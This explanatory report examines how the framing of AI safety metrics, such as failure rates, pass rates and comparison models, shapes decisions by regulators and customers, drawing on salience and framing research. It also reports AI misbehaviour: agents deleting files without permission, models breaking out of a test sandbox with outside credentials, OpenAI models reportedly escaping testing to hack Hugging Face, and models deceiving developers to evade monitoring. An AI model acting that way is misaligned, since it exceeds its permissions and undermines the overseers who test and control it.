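# How the presentation of safety metrics shifts decisions by regulators and customers

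## Safety metrics, the documents that carry them and the decisions they feed

A safety metric is a number meant to show how often, or how badly, a system fails in a way that could cause harm, such as the crash rate for a car or the complication rate for a surgery. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also publish safety metrics, which public authorities and customers can use when deciding what to do about a product. The same result can be presented truthfully in several ways, and readers do not always react to each one alike.

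Take an invented case. A developer gives its new AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) 10,000 test tasks in which it could delete files without permission. The agent does so in 100 of them. The previous version did so in 200 of the same tasks. The developer could accurately write any of these sentences:

- The agent respected file permissions in 99% of tests.
- The agent deleted files without permission in 100 tests.
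- The new agent makes half as many unauthorised deletions as its predecessor.
- The rate of unauthorised deletions fell by one percentage point.

A reader could turn any of these sentences into the others only with the full results. The second leaves out the number of tests. The third would also be true if the rate had fallen from 40% to 20%, but the product would then be far more dangerous.

### Terms

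The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, here 100 divided by 10,000, or 1%. Somebody has to choose what counts as an opportunity in the denominator, such as a prompt, an attempt, a user or a mile. Suppose the 10,000 tests were 500 scenarios run 20 times each, and all 100 deletions fell within 50 of those scenarios. It would then be correct to say that the agent failed in 1% of runs, or that it failed at least once in 10% of scenarios.

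A framing effect occurs when a different description of the same facts changes a reader's judgement. If customers who read "99% passed" rate the agent as safer than those who read "1% failed" do, that is a framing effect, because each phrase implies the other.

Salience is how strongly a piece of information draws attention, regardless of its relevance to the decision. Contrast can increase salience. A 1% failure rate stands out in a table where every rival scores 0.1%, but not in one where the rivals score 0.9% and 1.1%. Prominence can also increase salience. Prominence is how visible or easily recalled a piece of information is because of its position, size or repetition. For example, the agent's 1% failure rate is more prominent in the opening summary than in an appendix.

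The reference point is the level a reader treats as normal when judging whether a number is good or bad. A 1% failure rate will reassure a reader who expects 2% but not one who expects 0.1%. A developer that prints its previous version's score beside the new one offers readers a different reference point than if it had printed a competitor's score.

### Who writes the documents and who reads them

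AI safety metrics appear mainly in system cards, incident reports and regulatory filings. In a system card, an AI developer reports a model's test results, safeguards and known risks. The developer's staff write it, normally for the model's release, and customers, researchers, journalists and officials can read it. An incident report describes a particular failure and is published or sent to an authority. A regulatory filing is a document that a company must give a public authority, such as a transparency report or a securities prospectus, which investors also read. In most of these documents, the company describes the failures of a system it built itself.

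The categories overlap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new model. Under the statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer can meet that requirement by putting the required information in its system card. A customer comparing products and an official checking compliance can then use the same text, so the official also reads any wording the developer chose for the customer.

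### The decisions

A regulator can investigate a company, restrict a product, approve it, or seek new legislation. In the European Union, regulators of general-purpose AI models have been able to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall only since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The legal-affairs publication Lawfare reported that the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn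 on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) counted this among several reversals on the same question. The department justified the order by citing one suspected flaw, and if officials had a failure rate, it played no visible part in the decision.

Something close to government approval followed within the month. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, describes both events in a critical account, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that, after OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers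 share AI models, the company wanted a stricter version of a law it had once opposed.

Customers decide whether to buy a system, deploy it for a given task, or switch to another. How much weight they give to safety metrics is poorly documented, and they also weigh other considerations. The day after Anthropic withdrew its models, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and, according to Lawfare, marketed it on the promise of borderless access, an appeal to customers' fear of losing a supplier.

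Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) argues that high-stakes decisions on regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of benchmark results, which are scores on standard tests. Its main example is GPQA, a set of science questions that companies use to support much broader claims about reasoning. The warning is plausible, but it rests on examples about what models can do and does not establish how often safety metrics have misled regulators or buyers.

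### Duties to publish and report in late 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of that risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can choose how to present the results. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable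 statements made in good faith. It leaves open whether an accurate number in a flattering form could count as misleading.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties for large developers can reach $1 million per violation. The office's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model, but it need not include a denominator. The public cannot obtain the reports because the statute exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents. Unless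 the office adds figures on how widely companies use the models, lawmakers will receive counts without rates.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the OpenAI hack fell outside the law. Other states have still used SB 53 as a template. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, names New York and Illinois, and describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policy. On that view, lawmakers will draw on companies' disclosures when they write new laws, so the wording of a disclosure matters well beyond the company that wrote it.

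The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a provider can meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, after which regulators will presume that it complies with the Act. The Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to give the European AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. They may take up to 15 more business days if they send an interim version and the office accepts that they are acting in good faith.

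The Model Report is much fuller than California's summaries. It contains all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, an explanation of how the provider ran and scored each test, and comparisons with earlier versions and, where applicable, with human performance. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did and interpret the score for themselves. Customers get far less, because signatories publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

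The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A serious cybersecurity breach is therefore reportable in Europe even if it injures nobody. The European Commission has published a template for these reports (MLex, 2025).

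**The US federal government.** The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order created no duty to publish anything, and it expressly rules out reading its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

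The administration finalised the framework in August but did not make it public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the secrecy in September. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown. Conner's analysis for the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement licensing in all but name and cites the June order against Anthropic as the implicit threat behind it.

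A separate set of promises came from six companies that signed a White House accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The dated commitments also do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

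Regulators and customers often read different documents about the same model. The European AI Office can check a headline score against the underlying tests, while a customer usually has only the system card, in the form the developer chose.

### What kinds of evidence exist

None of these laws and cases shows whether wording has ever changed an official's mind. Three other sources of evidence address that question, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

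In a randomised experiment, researchers assign readers to groups by chance and give each group a different version of the same facts. If the groups' responses then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the presentation. These experiments can be unrealistic, because participants often read one paragraph and make a hypothetical choice about a product they will never use, whereas an official has a file and colleagues to consult, and a career at stake.

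Field studies follow real decisions in medicine, finance and consumer safety, such as what buyers did after a warning label changed. The stakes are genuine, but prices, news and competing products may have changed in the same months, so researchers have to argue that the label made the difference. Applying the result to AI requires a further inference, which is safer when the readers, the stakes and the amount of competing information are similar.

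Real cases involving AI are directly relevant, but they have no control group. The Commerce Department restricted two models in June 2026 after learning of a possible jailbreak, and no one knows whether it would have done the same if the facts had been presented as a failure rate. Such a case can establish what a company or an agency disclosed, in what form, and what happened next, but not that the form was the cause. Most of the causal evidence therefore comes from outside AI, and applying it to system cards is an inference.

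### Attention, judgement and decision

Studies also differ in whether they count a change in attention, judgement or decision as an effect. Attention changes when a reader looks longer at a number or recalls it better. Judgement changes when the reader's assessment does, such as a rating of the agent's risk from 0 to 100. A decision changes when the reader acts differently, such as by cancelling a purchase or opening an investigation. Many studies measure only attention or judgement because these are easy to measure, but an effect on either does not necessarily change the decision, since an analyst may notice a startling figure and correctly dismiss it.

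A description can change how risky a reader judges something to be without changing the reader's decision. Suppose readers act once their judged risk reaches 60 points, and an alarming description raises that judgement by 5 points compared with a neutral one. A reader who starts at 30 does nothing under either description, and a reader who starts at 80 acts under both. The alarming description changes the decision only for readers who start between 55 and 60. If 8 officials in 100 are in that range, it changes 8 decisions, but if none are, it changes none, even though the average rating still rises by 5 points. A small effect on judgement can also change many decisions when many readers start just below the threshold.

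Presentation cannot affect some legal thresholds. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, however developers describe them. Other provisions depend on judgement. A developer in California that finds a model deceiving it to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, must report the episode only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a standard the statute does not quantify.

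## How contrast and surprise change the weight given to a number

A customer choosing an AI agent has to weigh its failure rate against its price and usefulness, and how those numbers are displayed may change how much weight each one gets. In *Salience* (2022), the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer review a mathematical model of this process, which they developed in papers from 2012, 2013 and 2020 to explain how people choose gambles and consumer goods. Because they are reviewing their own model, their account of the evidence is favorable to it.

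The model rests on a distinction between top-down and bottom-up attention. People use top-down attention when they deliberately search for something, such as car keys in a messy drawer. Things that stand out, such as a red jacket among black tuxedos, draw bottom-up attention whether or not anyone is looking for them. In a 1980 experiment by Treisman and Gelade, people spotted a red T among blue Ls very quickly, and adding more blue Ls hardly slowed them. The search took longer when the other letters were blue Ts and red Ls, because neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. People also become worse at finding a target when an experimenter adds an irrelevant red object to a field of green ones, because the red object distracts them.

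Bordalo and colleagues assume that a number that stands out gets too much weight in a decision, and the rest get too little. Besides contrast and prominence, their model includes surprise as a source of salience. A number is surprising when it differs from what the reader remembers.

### A product's value as a weighted sum

The starting point is a reader whom the display does not affect. Each product has several attributes, such as price or failure rate. If a_k is the value of attribute k and π_k is the importance the reader attaches to it, the product's total value to that reader is

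V = Σ π_k a_k

The weight π_k is positive for attributes the reader wants and negative for those, like price, that count against the product.

Suppose a customer is choosing between two AI agents. Agent A finishes 80% of its tasks and deletes files without permission in 4% of them. Agent B finishes 70% and deletes files without permission in 2%. The customer scores each agent by adding one point for each percentage point of tasks finished and subtracting six for each percentage point of tasks with unauthorised deletions. Agent A scores 80 − 24 = 56 and Agent B scores 70 − 12 = 58, so the customer narrowly prefers B.

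The developers could instead report that their agents left files alone in 96% and 98% of tasks. A consistent customer would then add six points for each percentage point. The totals become 656 and 658, so B still leads by two points.

### Contrast and the distorted weights

Contrast enters through a salience function, σ(a, ā), which compares a product's number a with the average ā of the same attribute across all the products on display. The function never falls below zero and has an upper limit. It must also have two properties:

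- **Ordering.** Salience rises as a and ā move further apart. The price of a $1,000 laptop stands out more beside a $500 laptop than beside another at $1,000.
- **Diminishing sensitivity.** Salience falls if a and ā both rise by the same amount. A $100 difference is more noticeable between laptops that cost about $400 than between laptops that cost about $1,000.

The two properties can pull in opposite directions when a gap widens and the numbers also grow, so the result depends on the exact function. The economists often use this one because it is easy to work with:

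σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

It measures the gap in proportion to the size of the numbers.

The next step turns salience into weight. The distorted value of a product is

V̂ = Σ w_k π_k a_k

where w_k grows with the salience of attribute k and may shrink as other attributes become more salient. In the 2012 and 2013 versions of the model, the reader ranks a product's attributes from most to least salient and discounts each step down the ranking by a factor δ, between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the most salient attribute counts in full, the next counts half and the third a quarter. (The economists then rescale the weights to keep their total constant. In the example of the two agents, this multiplies both scores by the same factor and does not affect which one wins.)

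The deletion rate has a salience of 0.14 for Agent A and 0.20 for Agent B, compared with about 0.03 for the share of tasks finished. Because the deletion rate is more salient for both agents, the customer gives finished tasks half their proper weight. Agent A then scores 40 − 24 = 16 and Agent B scores 35 − 12 = 23, so B's lead grows from two points to seven.

When the same results are shown as 96% and 98%, the salience of file safety is only about 0.005, because a two-point gap is small relative to numbers that large. Finished tasks now stand out more, so the customer halves the weight on file safety instead. Agent A scores 80 + 288 = 368 and Agent B scores 70 + 294 = 364, so the customer switches to Agent A, which deletes files twice as often. The 2020 version of the model drops the ranking and sets each weight equal to the attribute's salience, and it produces the same reversal.

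### The sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5.2

The formula can also be applied to real test results, which are more familiar. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported how it behaved in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. The new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and 39% for Mythos 5. Pogorelec (2026) covered the release for the trade site Help Net Security in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

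| Numbers shown together | Average | Salience of the Mythos 5.2 number |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% failed, beside 3.3% for Opus 5.5 | 3.2% | 0.02 |
| 3.1% failed, beside 39% for Mythos 5 | 21.05% | 0.74 |
| 3.1% failed, beside both | 15.1% | 0.66 |
| 96.9% passed, beside 96.7% for Opus 5.5 | 96.8% | 0.0005 |
| 96.9% passed, beside 61% for Mythos 5 | 78.95% | 0.10 |

In the second row, for instance, the average of 3.1 and 39 is 21.05. The numbers 3.1 and 21.05 differ by 17.95, and dividing that by their sum, 24.15, gives 0.74. Replacing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5 as the comparator makes the same 3.1% nearly fifty times as salient. Expressing the Mythos 5 comparison as pass rates leaves the gap between the two models at 35.9 percentage points but cuts the salience to about a seventh. Measuring each number directly against its comparator would give 0.85 for the failure rates and 0.23 for the pass rates,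 so the pattern does not depend on taking an average first.

This calculation only illustrates the model. Nobody has tested whether customers or officials give more weight to the 3.1% when 39% stands beside it. The calculation also assumes that people respond in proportion to the percentages. The formula gives a failure rate of 0% a salience of exactly 1 whatever the comparator, so 0% beside 0.1% would stand out more than 3.1% beside 39%. This violates the ordering property, under which 0% should stand out more beside 39% than beside 0.1%.

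The trade press treated the sandbox result as news. Pogorelec's headline includes "less sandbox-breaking behavior", and the SecurityWeek article by Kovacs (2026) is titled *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Neither headline includes the model used for comparison. "Less" and "fewer" are accurate whether Mythos 5.2 is compared with Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5, but in a run of 1,000 scenarios the difference would be two scenarios for Opus 5.5 and 359 for Mythos 5.

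### Kontek's criticism of the ranking

Both headlines also mention bug hunting, so a reader has two attributes to weigh. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. When Mythos 5.2 is compared with Opus 5.5, the bug-hunting score has a salience of 0.024 and the sandbox score 0.016. With δ = 0.5, a reader who cares equally about both would give sandbox behaviour half the weight of bug hunting.

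Suppose Opus 5.5 had failed in 3.5% of sandbox scenarios instead of 3.3%. That change of 0.2 percentage points in a competitor's result would raise the salience of the sandbox score to 0.031 and move it to the top of the ranking. Its weight would rise from half that of bug hunting to twice as much.

Kontek (2016) showed that such jumps can make it impossible to use the model to find the sure sum a person would accept in place of a gamble. For example, a person might value a gamble at $70 when the alternative is any sure sum up to $50, because the possible win is then the more striking outcome. Above $50, the possible loss becomes more striking and the gamble's value drops to $40. This person takes the gamble over every sum up to $50 and the money at every sum above it, so no sum is worth exactly as much as the gamble.

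Bordalo and colleagues accept that the ranked version has this problem, but reply that their 2013 paper also offers a continuous one. The 2020 version has no ranking either. In the sandbox example, the 2020 version's weight on sandbox behaviour would climb steadily from about two thirds to about four thirds of its weight on bug hunting. Dropping the ranking removes the problem but makes the results depend more heavily on the exact shape of the salience function. Bordalo and colleagues say only that future work may find ways to measure it.

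### Surprise and remembered norms

A number presented alone can still be far from the reader's reference point. In the 2020 version of the model, that reference point is a norm, which replaces the average ā. The norm is an average of the values the reader recalls for the same or similar products. Three patterns in memory determine what the reader recalls. People more easily recall frequent experiences, they more easily recall experiences similar to what is in front of them, and what they recall first makes other memories harder to recall. For example, someone asked to name white things in a kitchen thinks of milk, then yogurt or cheese, and is less likely to think of plates.

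Suppose three readers see only that Mythos 5.2 failed in 3.1% of sandbox scenarios. The salience of that number is 0.85 for a reader who remembers 39% for Mythos 5, and 0.03 for one who remembers 3.3% for Opus 5.5. It is highest, at 0.94, for a third reader who expects 0.1% from experience with ordinary software, but for this reader the number is bad news. The salience function measures the size of a gap but not its direction.

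A norm can also come from a reminder. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of a diner who is ready to order a $60 bottle of wine until someone mentions that a shop sells it for $30. Similarly, an older model's failure rate, printed beside the new model's, can become the norm for judging the new rate, even for readers who had never heard of the older model.

### Why a strikingly low failure rate can count against a product

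The model has difficulty with attributes that count against a product, a problem the economists discuss in terms of price. Suppose a kettle is worth $18 to a shopper, normally costs $20, and costs $10 today. The low price is surprising, so the shopper gives price more weight, but price can only subtract from the kettle's value. With δ = 0.5 and rescaled weights, the shopper multiplies the kettle's quality by two thirds and its price by four thirds. The kettle's net value is then 12 − 13.33 = −1.33, so the shopper refuses it because the price is unusually low. If the kettle had always cost $10, nothing would have been surprising and the shopper would have bought it.

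The same would happen with a failure rate. A surprisingly low rate would make readers give failure more weight and value the product less. This does no harm when readers have to choose one of the products, because the extra weight favours whichever fails least. It matters when readers can reject every product, as regulators can, or customers deciding whether to use AI agents at all.

The 2020 paper proposes a repair for the valuation of a single product. The reader starts from the remembered norm, written aⁿ_k, and adjusts towards the actual value by an amount that depends on how surprising it is:

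V = Σ π_k [aⁿ_k + σ(a_k, aⁿ_k) × (a_k − aⁿ_k)]

The kettle's price has a salience of one third, so the shopper moves a third of the way from $20 to $10 and reacts as if the price were $16.67. The kettle is worth $18, so the shopper buys it. A surprisingly low price now always raises a product's value.

For the sandbox results, the repaired formula predicts that a reader who remembers 39% will move 85% of the way down to 3.1% and react as if the rate were about 8.4%. A reader who remembers 3.3% will react as if it were 3.3%. A worse predecessor therefore makes the improvement look larger but also makes Mythos 5.2 look riskier, which a developer might not expect. This prediction holds only because the salience function used here cannot exceed 1. With a function that can, readers could overshoot and judge the rate to be lower than it is.

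### Numbers the reader does not see

Some attributes never appear in front of the reader at all. A fully rational customer would notice that a launch announcement left out the failure rate and might assume the worst. In the model, the visible numbers absorb attention and make the missing ones harder to recall. If the reader thinks of hidden attribute k with probability r_k, the product's value is on average

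V̂ = Σ(visible) w_k π_k a_k + Σ(hidden) r_k w̃_k π_k aⁿ_k

The first sum covers the displayed attributes, and contrast and surprise distort their weights. The second covers the hidden attributes, which count for less because r_k is below 1. Their weight w̃_k reflects only contrast, because a reader cannot be surprised by a value they do not see. The reader also has to use the remembered norm in place of each hidden value.

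Whether an omission helps a developer therefore depends on what its readers remember. Leaving aside contrast and surprise, suppose Anthropic had announced the bug-hunting score of Mythos 5.2 without the sandbox result. Readers who remember 39% and who think of sandbox behaviour with probability r would, on average, hold 39 × r percentage points of failure against the new model. If the result were printed, they would hold 3.1 points against it, so leaving it out is the worse choice when r exceeds 8%. Among readers who remember 3.3%, leaving it out is the better choice unless r exceeds 94%. This account thus predicts that developers gain most from leaving out a failure rate when it has stayed the same or become worse. A reader who never reaches a number deep inside a long system card is in much the same position as one who was never given it.

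### Focusing and relative thinking

Other economists start from the range of an attribute, the distance between its highest and lowest values among the options. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's (2013) model of focusing, people give too much weight to the attribute with the largest range. In Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein's (2021) model of relative thinking, people give too little weight to differences on that attribute, because a wide range makes any given difference look small.

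The two theories make opposite predictions about what happens when a developer adds a model with a very bad result to a table. Suppose a customer is choosing between Mythos 5.2 at 3.1% and Opus 5.5 at 3.3%. Adding Mythos 5 at 39% widens the range from 0.2 percentage points to 35.9. According to the focusing model, the customer now cares more about sandbox behaviour, so the 0.2-point advantage of Mythos 5.2 counts for more. According to relative thinking, the advantage counts for less because 0.2 points looks negligible on a scale that runs up to 39%. The salience model makes the same prediction as the focusing model, because adding the third number raises the salience of both low rates from about 0.02 to about 0.65.

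Only the salience model predicts that reporting passes instead of failures will change people's choices. Failure rates of 3.1% and 39% differ by 35.9 points, as do the corresponding pass rates of 96.9% and 61%. A theory that uses only ranges therefore gives no reason for choices to change. The proportional salience function does, because of diminishing sensitivity. Evidence that wording affects readers would support something like diminishing sensitivity and count against range as a complete explanation. Bordalo and colleagues also note that, unlike the range theories, their model allows different attributes to be salient for different products in the same table.

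Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues (2022) found evidence for focusing in choices between earlier and later payoffs, and Bushong and colleagues offered evidence for relative thinking. Some results fit more than one theory. Soltani and colleagues (2012) showed participants a risky gamble, a safe one, and a third that was better than the risky one, then withdrew the third before they chose. Participants became more likely to pick the safe gamble. Soltani's team explained this by the range of the options, much as Bushong and colleagues would. Bordalo and colleagues instead argue that participants remembered the withdrawn gamble's prize, so the risky gamble's prize was no longer surprising by comparison. It is not known which effect would prevail in a table of failure rates.

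### Laboratory tests with gambles

The most distinctive tests of the salience model concern gambles, and none involved a safety metric or an AI document. They build on a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, people make two choices. One choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. People tend to take the certain money. The other choice is between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400, with nothing otherwise, and people tend to prefer the chance of $2,500.

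The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options. Under standard economic theory, removing the same thing from both options should not change anyone's preference. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological alternative, attributes the switch to people overweighting small probabilities. They give a lot of weight to the 1% chance of nothing in the first choice, but very little to the difference between 33% and 34% in the second.

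In the salience model, people switch because they give more weight to the outcomes that contrast most. In the first choice, the most striking possibility is getting nothing when they could have had a certain $2,400, so they choose the safe option. In the second, the most striking possibility is that the riskier gamble pays $2,500 while the other pays nothing, so they choose the riskier gamble.

To separate the two explanations, researchers can change how the gambles relate to each other while keeping the odds of each one the same. Suppose a single spin of a wheel settles both gambles in the second choice:

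| Chance | Riskier gamble pays | Safer gamble pays |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 66% | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $0 | $2,400 |

Each gamble has the same payoffs and probabilities as before, so prospect theory predicts the same choice. But the riskier gamble can no longer pay $2,500 while the safer one pays nothing. The sharpest contrast is now in the last row, where the riskier gamble loses, so the salience model predicts that people will switch to the safer one. According to Bordalo and colleagues, the puzzle disappears when the gambles are presented this way, both in their own 2012 experiments and in those by Frydman and Mormann (2020) and Bruhin and colleagues (2020).

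Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2020) extended the test to gambles with a small chance of a large prize, which people usually find attractive. When two such gambles win together, the most striking difference between them may be how much they pay when they lose. The researchers found that people then prefer the gamble with the less extreme prize. A theory based only on the probabilities of each gamble cannot explain this result either.

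These experiments are good evidence that people react to how the options' outcomes are paired, and not only to each option's odds. Readers of system cards might react in the same way. Suppose the newer model, Mythos 5.2, had failed in 31 of 1,000 scenarios and the older Opus 5.5 in 33. Mythos's 31 failures could all be in scenarios that Opus also failed, or all in scenarios that Opus passed. The overall rates would be the same either way. A table listing each scenario would show every case where Mythos failed and Opus did not, and the salience model predicts that readers would give those cases more weight than the totals justify.

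A separate experiment supports the link from attention to choice. Pachur and colleagues (2018) varied how long participants saw the possible gains and losses of a gamble. Those who saw the losses for longer avoided losses more strongly in their choices. Because the researchers controlled the viewing time, the extra attention probably caused the change in choices. Their earlier experiment had left the direction of the effect uncertain because they only measured where people looked.

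Lian and colleagues (2019) studied surprise using experiments and market data on investors who had recently earned high returns. When returns fell, these investors were much more willing to choose a risky asset with an expected return of, say, 6% over a safe one paying 1%. On the salience account, 1% looked shockingly low compared with the rates they remembered, so they focused on returns and neglected risk. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues (2017) tested a more specific prediction that shoppers become more sensitive to a price when it is higher than they expected, but less sensitive to price differences where they expect prices to be high, as with wine in an expensive restaurant. Their experiment, which controlled for the quality of the goods, supported this prediction.

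If the same holds for failure rates, readers should react less to a rate as it becomes familiar. Bordalo and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern in consumers who see the same reminder over several periods, since a response that starts strong and then weakens would be a sign of overreaction. Researchers could apply the same test to customers who receive a new system card with every release.

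## Reporting successes or reporting failures

The salience model predicts that a 4% failure rate can weigh more in a decision than a 96% success rate, although each number implies the other. Psychologists use the term attribute framing for describing the same property in either positive or negative terms. *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988) reports the standard example, an experiment in which consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat".

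The difference shrank once the consumers had tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth explain this as averaging, in which people combine the label with the evidence from tasting, so the label counts for less. Customers can try out an AI agent too, but they learn less about rare failures from a trial than they learn about beef from tasting it. If an agent deletes files without permission in 1% of tasks, a customer who tries it on 50 tasks has about a 60% chance of seeing no deletion at all. That customer still has to rely on the developer's number and how it is worded.

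### Choices between a certain result and a gamble

Risky-choice framing is a different effect that requires a choice between a certain option and an uncertain one. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain result. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths: under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain result.

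Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further life counts for a little less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, while "die" sets it at zero. If we use the square root as a simple stand-in for diminishing value, saving 200 people is worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3, or about 8.2, so the certain result looks better. Losing 400 people counts as −√400 = −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts as about −16.3, so the gamble looks less bad.

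A weakness of the original wording is that each group reads only half of the result. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who die, and "400 people will die" leaves out the 200 who live. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 combinations of wordings on 906 people online and 521 students. The usual pattern could grow, disappear or reverse depending on which halves the descriptions included. A considerable effect remained when the design balanced the wordings, so the mismatch explains only part of it.

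Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, separated these kinds of framing partly to clear up apparent confusions in the research. The distinction matters for safety metrics because a failure rate in a system card is normally attribute framing. Risky-choice framing would apply if, for example, an official had to choose between a safeguard that was certain to prevent a third of expected incidents and an untested one that might prevent all of them or none.

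### Associations and the order of thoughts

The simplest explanation of attribute framing is that words have associations. "Lean" calls up pleasant thoughts and "fat" unpleasant ones, and these affect people's ratings. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, objects that this can only explain pairs in which one word has good associations and the other bad ones. Experiments have also found framing effects with neutral words, such as "full" and "empty".

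Query theory instead attributes framing effects to the order in which people think of reasons. A reader deciding whether to buy an agent asks why they should and why they shouldn't, and the answers to whichever question comes first make the answers to the other harder to recall. The reader starts with reasons to buy after seeing "99% passed" and with reasons not to after seeing "1% failed".

*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 27 papers on this idea. It measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). Framing had a modest effect on the order of people's thoughts (d = 0.34). The effect of framing on choice was d = 0.92 when experimenters did not intervene in that order, and 0.39 when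 they did. If answers follow a bell curve, an average person in one group would score higher than about 82% of the other group at d = 0.92, and about 65% at d = 0.39.

This is good evidence that the order of thoughts causes part of the effect, because the experimenters changed the order themselves. It also suggests an easy precaution, which is for officials to write down their reasons for concern before they read a developer's summary. But much of the effect remained when the order was changed, and the 27 papers covered gambles, choices between earlier and later rewards, and choices among options with several attributes. It is therefore uncertain how much of the effect would disappear for a single failure rate.

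### What a choice of words reveals

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, argue that the reader's response can be a reasonable inference, whereas both of those explanations treat it as a kind of error. A reader learns both the fact and how somebody chose to state it, and that choice can also carry information. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

The argument needs only one assumption. Let C be something the reader wants to know, such as whether a product fails more often than most. Suppose writers are more likely to use wording A when C is true than when it is false:

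P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the only alternative is wording B, it follows from the rules of probability that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

A reader who sees wording A should therefore assign C a higher probability than a reader who sees wording B does. Two sentences can give a reader different information even when they are logically equivalent, meaning that neither can be true without the other.

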